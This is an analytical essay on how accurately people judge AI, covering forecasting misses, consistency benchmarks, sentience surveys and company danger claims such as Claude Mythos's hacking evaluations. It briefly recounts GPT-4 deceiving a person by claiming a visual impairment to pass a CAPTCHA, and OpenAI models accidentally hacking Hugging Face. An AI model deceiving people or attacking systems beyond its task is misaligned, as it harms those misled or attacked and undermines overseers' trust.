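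Many of these predictions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). LEAP asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Todd, who had joined the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which its AI agents had found.

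| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need for it | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
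| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The last row is the most striking because the people who were wrong by 28 years had published at top AI conferences. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who believed Marcus then was less accurately informed than someone who believed Schmidt.

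Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several of them were his own. Most of the forecasts he scored concern tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point, and Todd's own forecast of AI companies' revenue may have been too high. Epoch AI's earlier *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covered only forecasts for 2025 and found smaller misses than Todd did. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of using a computer.

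None of the forecasts in these comparisons was badly wrong in the other direction. The errors grew in 2026, when the gap on FrontierMath reached 62 points. LEAP's public group probably follows AI more closely than most people do, since many of its members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. Forecasts from people who pay less attention to AI may have been even less accurate.

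Todd's comparison helps distinguish claims about current products from forecasts, which critics of hype often conflate. A company can overstate what its present product does, as Workado and Presto did, while its chief executive forecasts the next two years better than independent experts. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18. That is a good forecasting record but a poor reason to buy a product today, because a customer who paid for a feature promised in six months could have waited 18. So evidence that companies exaggerate what their products do does not show that people expect too much of the technology.

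Forecasts also don't measure what people believe about current AI. Someone who underestimated next year's mathematics score may have an accurate or even inflated idea of what the chatbot on their phone can do. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people what current models can do and then test the models.

### How reliable people think AI is

Of the questions pollsters commonly ask, those about trust come closest to measuring whether people think AI is reliable. YouGov (2026) reported that in a poll for the Economist on 13–16 February 2026, 58% of Americans said they did not trust AI much or at all, while 35% had at least a fair amount of trust in it. In the same poll, 23% used AI regularly. But "trust" can refer to whether the answers are correct, whether the company protects personal data, or whether the industry means well. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal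 information less secure, and someone with that concern may say they distrust AI while believing that its answers are mostly right.

How people use AI suggests more confidence than this. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 42% use chatbots to look up information, and 20% use them for medical advice. People may read the answers sceptically or check them, but the survey did not measure whether they do.

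*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, measures consistency directly with 544 questions that people can usually answer in about a minute without special knowledge. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that need the same skill but differ in names, layout or other details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools such as web search. The two main measures are how often a single answer was right and how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

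| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Small differences in the first column become large ones in the second. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8% would give only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row (0.978¹⁶). It reached 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Asking the best model the same question again will therefore seldom expose a mistake, although it often would with a weaker model, whose answers vary more between tries.

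The models also make mistakes where people wouldn't expect them. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had most trouble with tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64), though people and models answered partly different questions. Roughly 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. In about four-fifths of the failed cases, the model's response included no expression of doubt or alternative answer.

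People can therefore underrate a model's best work or overrate its consistency. A user who sees a model miscount some keys may conclude that it can't reason, and so dismiss the news that a similar model has proved a theorem. Another user who hears about the theorem may give the model a thousand receipts to read without checking any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* measures only the models, so it can't show how many people make either mistake. But *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on human reactions to AI, describes research in which users took fluent answers as evidence of understanding, even where the models' behaviour on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise.

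The exam makes AI look less reliable than it would on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media and kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. The people who took the test were not asked to do it 16 times. They correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, which is a lower share than the best models managed on a single try across all the questions.

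### Knowing less and using more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), drawing on data from several countries and six further studies, reports that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. Respondents to the paper's four surveys expected the opposite, that people who understand AI would be the keenest to use it.

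People who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, and Tully and colleagues explain this by a greater tendency to see AI as magical. Differences in how capable, ethical or threatening people thought AI was did not account for the link. If they are right, a film like Google's Gemini video could make people keener on a product without changing how accurate they think it is, and surveys that ask only what people think AI can do would miss the effect.

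The finding is less general than it first appeared. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalyses one of the studies by Tully and colleagues, which had combined how often people used text tools such as ChatGPT with whether they had ever tried any of several less common products with an AI label. When the two were analysed separately, low knowledge was linked more strongly to having tried the less common products. The combined result is therefore "not clean evidence" of a general tendency, and firms that target less knowledgeable customers may overestimate how much those customers will keep using the product. The reanalysis did not survey new people or cover the other studies by Tully and colleagues.

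### Whether people think AI has a mind

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate how capable ChatGPT is of having subjective experiences, from 1 ("clearly not an experiencer") to 100 ("clearly an experiencer"). About two-thirds chose a number above 1.

The Live Science headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* overstates this. Someone who answered 5 probably meant that they couldn't rule out such experiences. The article does explain that people without training may not mean the same thing by "consciousness" as a neuroscientist does.

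The AIMS survey asks whether any robots or AIs that exist now are sentient, and respondents can answer yes, no or not sure. The survey defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

| Survey | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2021 | 18% | | |
| AIMS, 2023 | 19% | 42% | 39% |
| AIMS, late 2024, sample that matches the US population (1,099 people) | 17% | 45% | 38% |
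| The same questions, late 2024, on the recruitment site Prolific (1,510 people) | 11% | 64% | 25% |

A headline writer could report either that two-thirds of Americans think AI may be conscious or that one in six does. Most of the difference comes from the treatment of doubt. In the 2024 survey, 55% of Americans answered "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether some existing AI is sentient, which is not far from the proportion in Colombatto and Fleming's study who chose a number above 1. Wording also matters. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that people in the 2023 wave gave "large language models" lower ratings than "AIs". "AIs" may bring to mind the talking robots of films, while the technical term suggests software.

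Survey results also depend on who is sampled. Researchers often recruit paid online volunteers through Prolific because it is quick and its participants answer carefully. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users gave significantly different answers from the nationally representative group on 82% of the survey's questions, even though the researchers had paid for Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The Prolific group was more highly educated, less religious and much more familiar with AI, and adjusting for such differences did not close the gap. Experiments with these volunteers can still show whether a video changes beliefs, but their average ratings may not match those of the whole country.

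The share of Americans who think that sentient AI exists hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, even though ChatGPT was released in the middle of that period and chatbots received heavy publicity. The samples were probably large enough to detect a change of more than about three percentage points. The Sentience Institute reports that only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 changed significantly, but one of them was how much mind people saw in existing AIs, such as the capacity to think analytically. People seem to have become more willing to say that AI thinks, but not more willing to say that it feels. This fits the results of *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), which treats attributions of experience as distinct from attributions of intelligence.

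The newest AIMS answers are two years old, and many more people have talked to a chatbot since then. In late 2024, only 29% of the representative sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that by February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 4% used them for companionship.

There is no agreed test for sentience, so nobody can say how many of the 17% are mistaken. A confident "yes" goes against the view of most specialists, who doubt that current systems are sentient, but "not sure" is harder to call an error.

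### What is known about policymakers

There is far less evidence about what the people who write and enforce laws believe. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Their paper, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), reports a mixture of concern, optimism and uncertainty, with many officials feeling unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

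This evidence is useful but limited. The officials rated their own preparation, and nobody tested what they knew, so the survey can't show whether they overestimated or underestimated AI's capabilities. A city councillor may know less about AI than a senator with specialist staff, or more after buying software for the city. The later wave came before most of the advances that forecasters failed to predict.

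Expert panels give only indirect evidence of what policymakers believe. Of LEAP's 277 experts in the summer of 2025, 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, who brief legislators and draft proposals. The expert group, including these staff, probably underestimated the pace of AI progress. The legislators they advise may not share their views.

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The result reflects officials' reputation rather than their knowledge of AI, and people may have answered for political reasons.

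Legislators are hard to survey because there are few of them, their staff often answer for them, and an answer that became public could embarrass them. Confidential interviews might work better, particularly if the interviewer asked specific questions, such as how often a leading chatbot misreads a chart or whether AI has settled a famous open problem in mathematics. The answers would show whether a lawmaker's picture of AI was out of date, too generous or both. Asking the lawmaker to recall a particular demonstration or briefing would also show where that picture came from.

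### Why one survey cannot trace a belief to marketing

Suppose a poll finds that 40% of people who saw a company's film believe its robot can do housework unaided, compared with 30% of people who didn't see it. That ten-point gap could appear even if the film persuaded nobody, because people who already admire robots are more likely to watch films about them and may also read more about robots in the news.

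Personal use of chatbots is another possible cause of these beliefs, and it grew quickly over the same years as the marketing. Pew found that 33% of American adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and that 49% used one in 2026, though it changed the question slightly between the two surveys. Using a chatbot can inform people or mislead them. Colombatto and Fleming found that more frequent users of such tools attributed more consciousness to them. In the AIMS comparison, however, the sample with more experience of AI was less likely to believe that sentient AI exists. Neither result shows how use affects belief, because in both cases the frequent users differed from other people in other ways, and believing that a chatbot has feelings could itself be a reason to talk to it more.

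A chatbot's own words also affect what people believe about it, regardless of how it is advertised. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review that also covers AI, describes research in which phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past led readers to attribute more consciousness to a system. It also mentions the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. He came to believe this by talking to the model, and Google rejected his claim.

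News and fiction are harder to separate from marketing, since journalists report company announcements and companies borrow from films. The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. When Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which long predate current products. These answers suggest that fiction is no longer most people's first association with AI, but it can still shape their expectations.

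Surveying the same people more than once can narrow the possible explanations. In the example above, suppose the pollsters had also questioned everyone before the film came out, and 36% of its future viewers and 28% of the others already believed the robot could do housework. Belief then rose by four points among viewers and two among everyone else. Only the extra two-point rise among viewers could be the effect of the film, a fifth of the ten-point gap in the single poll.

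Questioning the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. The margin of error on the change between two surveys is about

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of people who give an answer, *n* is the number of people in each survey, and *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers. For two separate samples of 1,000 people, *r* is zero, and if half of them give the answer, the margin is 4.4 points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and *r* is 0.8, it falls to 2 points. A shift of two people in a hundred, which is all that a widely seen exaggeration might cause, would be lost in the first design and on the edge of detection in the second.

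Few surveys of AI beliefs question the same people repeatedly. AIMS has asked many of the same questions since 2021, but of new respondents in each wave. LEAP returns to the same panel, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says this approach may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). However, LEAP asks its panelists for forecasts and doesn't ask which advertisements they have seen. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, listed changes in the same people over time among the topics that research on consciousness attributions had yet to explore.

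Pew may be in the best position to track how a major product launch affects beliefs about AI, because it surveys a standing group, the American Trends Panel, and could question some of the same people before and after the launch. But the people who saw the launch would have chosen to watch it, and something else might have changed their minds that week. Answering the same questions several times may also lead people to pay more attention to AI, and those who lose interest drop out. A panel could narrow down when a belief changed and in whom, but to establish that a particular film changed it, researchers would have to randomly assign who saw the film.

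## Company warnings of danger, and whether they are promotion

Some of the public's unease about AI may come from warnings by the companies that make it. A *danger claim* is a company's public statement that its own AI system is hazardous, often given as the reason for limiting access. Many critics regard danger claims as advertising, even though they tell people that the product could hurt them rather than exaggerating its benefits.

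### The argument that warnings are advertising

Investors who hear that a model could break into a bank may conclude that it can do almost anything. They may also see its maker as careful enough to find the danger and fit to decide who gets access. Journalists who write about a future catastrophe have less time to cover the harm that AI products do now.

These suspicions grew in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld a model from the public. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, cited Brian Phillips of the Ringer, who thought that "wildly overwrought claims" had driven the industry from the beginning and that it had used the "too dangerous to release" move before. In April the BBC published *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, which featured the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the linguist Emily Bender. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting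 with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender called the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and argued that they distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for a related problem, in which critics accept a company's boasts about its technology and present them as threats. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow applies the idea to Meta. Someone who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating, in an alarmed tone, what Mark Zuckerberg tells investors about the power of its advertising. When a company warns that its own technology is dangerous, both the boast and the warning come from the company.

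A company can mislead people with a true account, as one of the best-known stories about AI deception shows. OpenAI reported in its safety document for GPT-4 that the model got a person to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out robots by claiming to have a visual impairment. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Readers therefore credited the model with more initiative than it had shown, much as viewers of Google's Gemini video did when they could not see the typed hints. The magazine suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

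### How a profitable warning can be true

Critics often compare AI companies to carmakers. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines the Ford Motor Company announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison works well for a model that might deceive its users or escape control, because no customer wants that defect, but it works badly for a model that is good at hacking. Security firms will pay for software that finds weaknesses in computer systems, and criminals want the same ability. An accurate description of such a model therefore serves as both a warning and an advertisement, whatever the company intends.

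A company's profit motive makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but it gives readers no reason to think danger is less likely than they did before the warning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Because warnings bring publicity, there is a 90% chance the company would issue one if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it were not. After hearing the warning, the reader should put the chance of danger at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If a false warning would hurt the company, so that the chance of it issuing one was only 10%, the same warning should raise the reader's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

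Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concedes that almost every version of AI companies' message sounds suspicious, since they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development. But they work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, so they are often describing progress that the public and the government cannot yet see.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user began. It published only a small version, saying it feared people would use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages. That August two computer science graduates announced that they had rebuilt the full model using about $50,000 of cloud computing. In November OpenAI published the full version and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

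Sceptics now cite OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as the original false alarm, and it does look exaggerated for that model. It was more accurate as a forecast about later models. Within a few years, according to the FTC, subscribers to the writing tool Rytr were generating product reviews by the tens of thousands. OpenAI's months of delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model may also have prevented some misuse, but nobody can measure how much.

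### What Anthropic claimed and withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It said it wanted them to repair their systems before other developers built similar models.

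Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public.

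Outsiders could check very little of this at first. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, admitted that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) of some findings. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had written that exact report by April, but this doesn't show whether the flaw is serious.

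Contractors for Carlini and colleagues checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

### The sceptics' objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there, or compared the model with existing automated security tools. She later called the announcement "a marketing post". Both omissions matter. For example, a tool that reports 5,000 flaws, 4,500 of them false, mostly makes work for the people who have to check them.

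Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the "thousands" rested on only 198 manual reviews. That many reviews would have been enough to estimate a rate to within about five percentage points if Anthropic had chosen the findings at random, but its process sent the most severe-looking ones to human reviewers first.

The prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*. The computer scientist Cal Newport made the case at length in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, pointing out that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 such flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport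 called this solid but incremental progress, though it also means that Mythos failed about half as often.

Newport's most striking evidence was that small, freely available models had found the flaws Anthropic advertised. In a comment on the essay, a reader quoted the report by AISLE, the security company that ran the experiment. AISLE had shown the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had started from whole programs. AISLE disclosed this and called its results an upper bound on what the small models could do alone. The reader added that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because a claim he cited from the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, referred to the same work. People who retold the experiment left out the hints, as others had when they retold GPT-4's demonstration.

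Not every independent observer was sceptical. Willison (2026), a software developer with no part in the project, wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the day of the announcement.

### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, received early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus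 4.6.

The simulation was easier than most real targets. It had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute had also given the model network access and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

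The AI Security Institute published stronger results in May. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The new success on the second simulation is better evidence of improvement. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners had the newer version. The institute's April report therefore understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic had described.

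### Better than earlier models, but at what?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that the April argument had mixed together.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the second skill. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people saw little difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos, or used tests on which both scored near the maximum.

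The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos reported five problems, of which one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence doesn't rule out his view of Mythos's ability to find flaws, but it doesn't support LeCun's dismissal of the whole affair.

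Other users described a real but expensive improvement. According to The Decoder, the security company XBOW found that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, but that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quotes an executive at Cisco, one of Anthropic's partners, who thought the model helped experienced staff reduce false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

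### Error rates and severity

Anthropic answered Khlaaf's question about errors six weeks after she and others raised it. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those flaws. They found that 90.6% of the flaws they checked were real, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

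The low false-positive rate supports Anthropic's claim, but the second figure shows that the 89% agreement it reported in April was too high. People outside the project rated the flaws lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's public record of findings for the security firm VulnCheck. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. These are different samples, and maintainers may play down faults in their own software, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

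The headline claim of "thousands" is probably still true. Even if only half of the 6,202 deserved their rating, that would leave about 3,100 serious flaws in open-source software alone, assuming the checked ones are typical.

Garrity also doubted the claimed accuracy because, by his calculation, maintainers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings by September, fewer than the number Anthropic had withdrawn. This inference is weak because a withdrawal isn't always a false alarm. Anthropic's record also counts a finding as withdrawn if someone else had already reported it or if an edit gave it a new entry. Overworked volunteers may also leave flaws unfixed, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

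Still, the way the company counts its findings gives sceptics some reason for doubt. Anthropic (2026) explains on its progress page that its accuracy rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. In November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its findings duplicated one another. Totals that the company publishes and corrects are more useful than totals nobody can check, but the original figures were too high.

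### Events after the warning

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive had cited AISLE's results against Anthropic in April. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. The British simulations had left open whether AI agents could break into a real company. One incident involving another developer's models doesn't confirm what Anthropic wrote about Mythos, but it supports the broader warning.

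On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability by the company's own standard. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and needed to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely and restrict only its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A warning like this loses a company fewer sales than Anthropic's, because the company can sell nearly all of the product while it advertises the danger of the rest.

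### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July Anthropic had published some cryptography results openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on Cryptography Engineering (2026) that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because anyone could run it in a few hours. The AES attack was harder to check, since even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

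In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings that the public could not check. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Three days later the two companies said in a joint statement that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. They added that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for encryption that quantum computers could not break.

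Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre sells no AI, so its confirmation is more credible than the companies' own claims. But it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that organisations meet the centre's existing deadlines for changing their encryption. His confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, though it is almost no evidence of how serious they are.

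People guessed at the missing details. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes online fears that common forms of encryption were completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing an unrelated paper about the new standards that same week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

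The companies spent that weekend calming people down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they always profit from fear. But reassurance was also useful to them. CyberScoop notes that they argued against restricting American companies' research on cryptography, and a frightened Congress would be more likely to impose such limits. Anyone judging a company's claim about danger therefore has to consider what the company gains from that particular claim, even when it plays down the danger.

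### Five tests for a danger claim

These cases suggest five questions to ask about a danger claim. Does it contain anything measurable? Has anyone outside the company tested the system? How often are the company's findings wrong? What does the company lose by giving the warning? What did later evidence show? Khlaaf makes the first a condition for taking a claim seriously. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said of scientific claims, in a remark the AI Now Institute reproduced in September.

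| Test | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cryptography findings, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable content | Little; mostly a forecast of misuse | Counts of flaws and benchmark scores | None in public |
| Outside testers | The public, for smaller versions at first | The British institute, partners and security firms | Government agencies only |
| Error rates | None | Severity agreement on 198 reports; full rates six weeks later | None in public |
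| Cost to the company | Small; OpenAI had no such product to sell | No general sale at launch; up to $100 million in credits | Faster replacement of its own encryption |
| Later confirmation | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Skill at attacks confirmed; severity of flaws overstated | "New" and "valid", according to Britain; seriousness unknown |

The Mythos claim does best, but it would have looked much weaker on the day of the announcement, when readers had a large number, a small unrepresentative check and a promise of later disclosure. Most of the entries in its column that favour Anthropic depend on work outsiders did over the next two months. Outsiders can also lose access to the model. A US directive later blocked foreign nationals, including the British institute, from using Mythos, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually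 happened*.

Cost is the easiest of the tests to misjudge. The credits were for Anthropic's own computing, so they cost the company less than $100 million, and they introduced large firms to a product those firms would later have to buy. The Decoder reported that Mythos could cost five times as much as an Opus model. A company might want to ration such an expensive model even if it were harmless. Anthropic did give up general sales, which a purely commercial launch would have included, but outsiders can't calculate how much money it lost by doing so.

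If software makers fix their flaws because of a warning, the attacks it predicted may never happen, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Testers can partly avoid this problem by checking directly whether the system has the ability the warning describes, as the British institute did. For secret findings, a company could publish a hash of the full report, as Anthropic did with the vulnerabilities it found, and release the report once the weakness no longer matters.

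### Credulity and dismissal

Days after the Mythos announcement, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that such a tool, if widely available, would let every criminal and terrorist organisation hack "any major infrastructure system". Newport quotes the column as an example of credulity, and the British tests support the criticism, since they showed success only against weakly defended networks. Social media users later claimed that Mythos had hacked the NSA. A senator had actually described a controlled exercise in which the agency used the model to probe its own networks. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections of viral claims rarely spread as widely as the claims.

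Newport advises people to "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until someone independent verifies it. That is reasonable when a company offers no support for a claim, but readers can easily go from discounting the claim to believing it is false. Newport suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, which later evidence contradicts. A hospital that accepted this guess in April would have had less reason to hurry its security updates, though the British institute recommended prompt updates whatever one thinks of Mythos. Todd's comparison showed that sceptics of the industry's forecasts have a similar record.

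If the public treats every warning as a sales pitch, companies also have less reason to be open, because a developer that reports a dangerous ability will face ridicule it could have avoided by keeping quiet. People will discount independent evidence too if they assume that a government test supporting a company must be part of its marketing.

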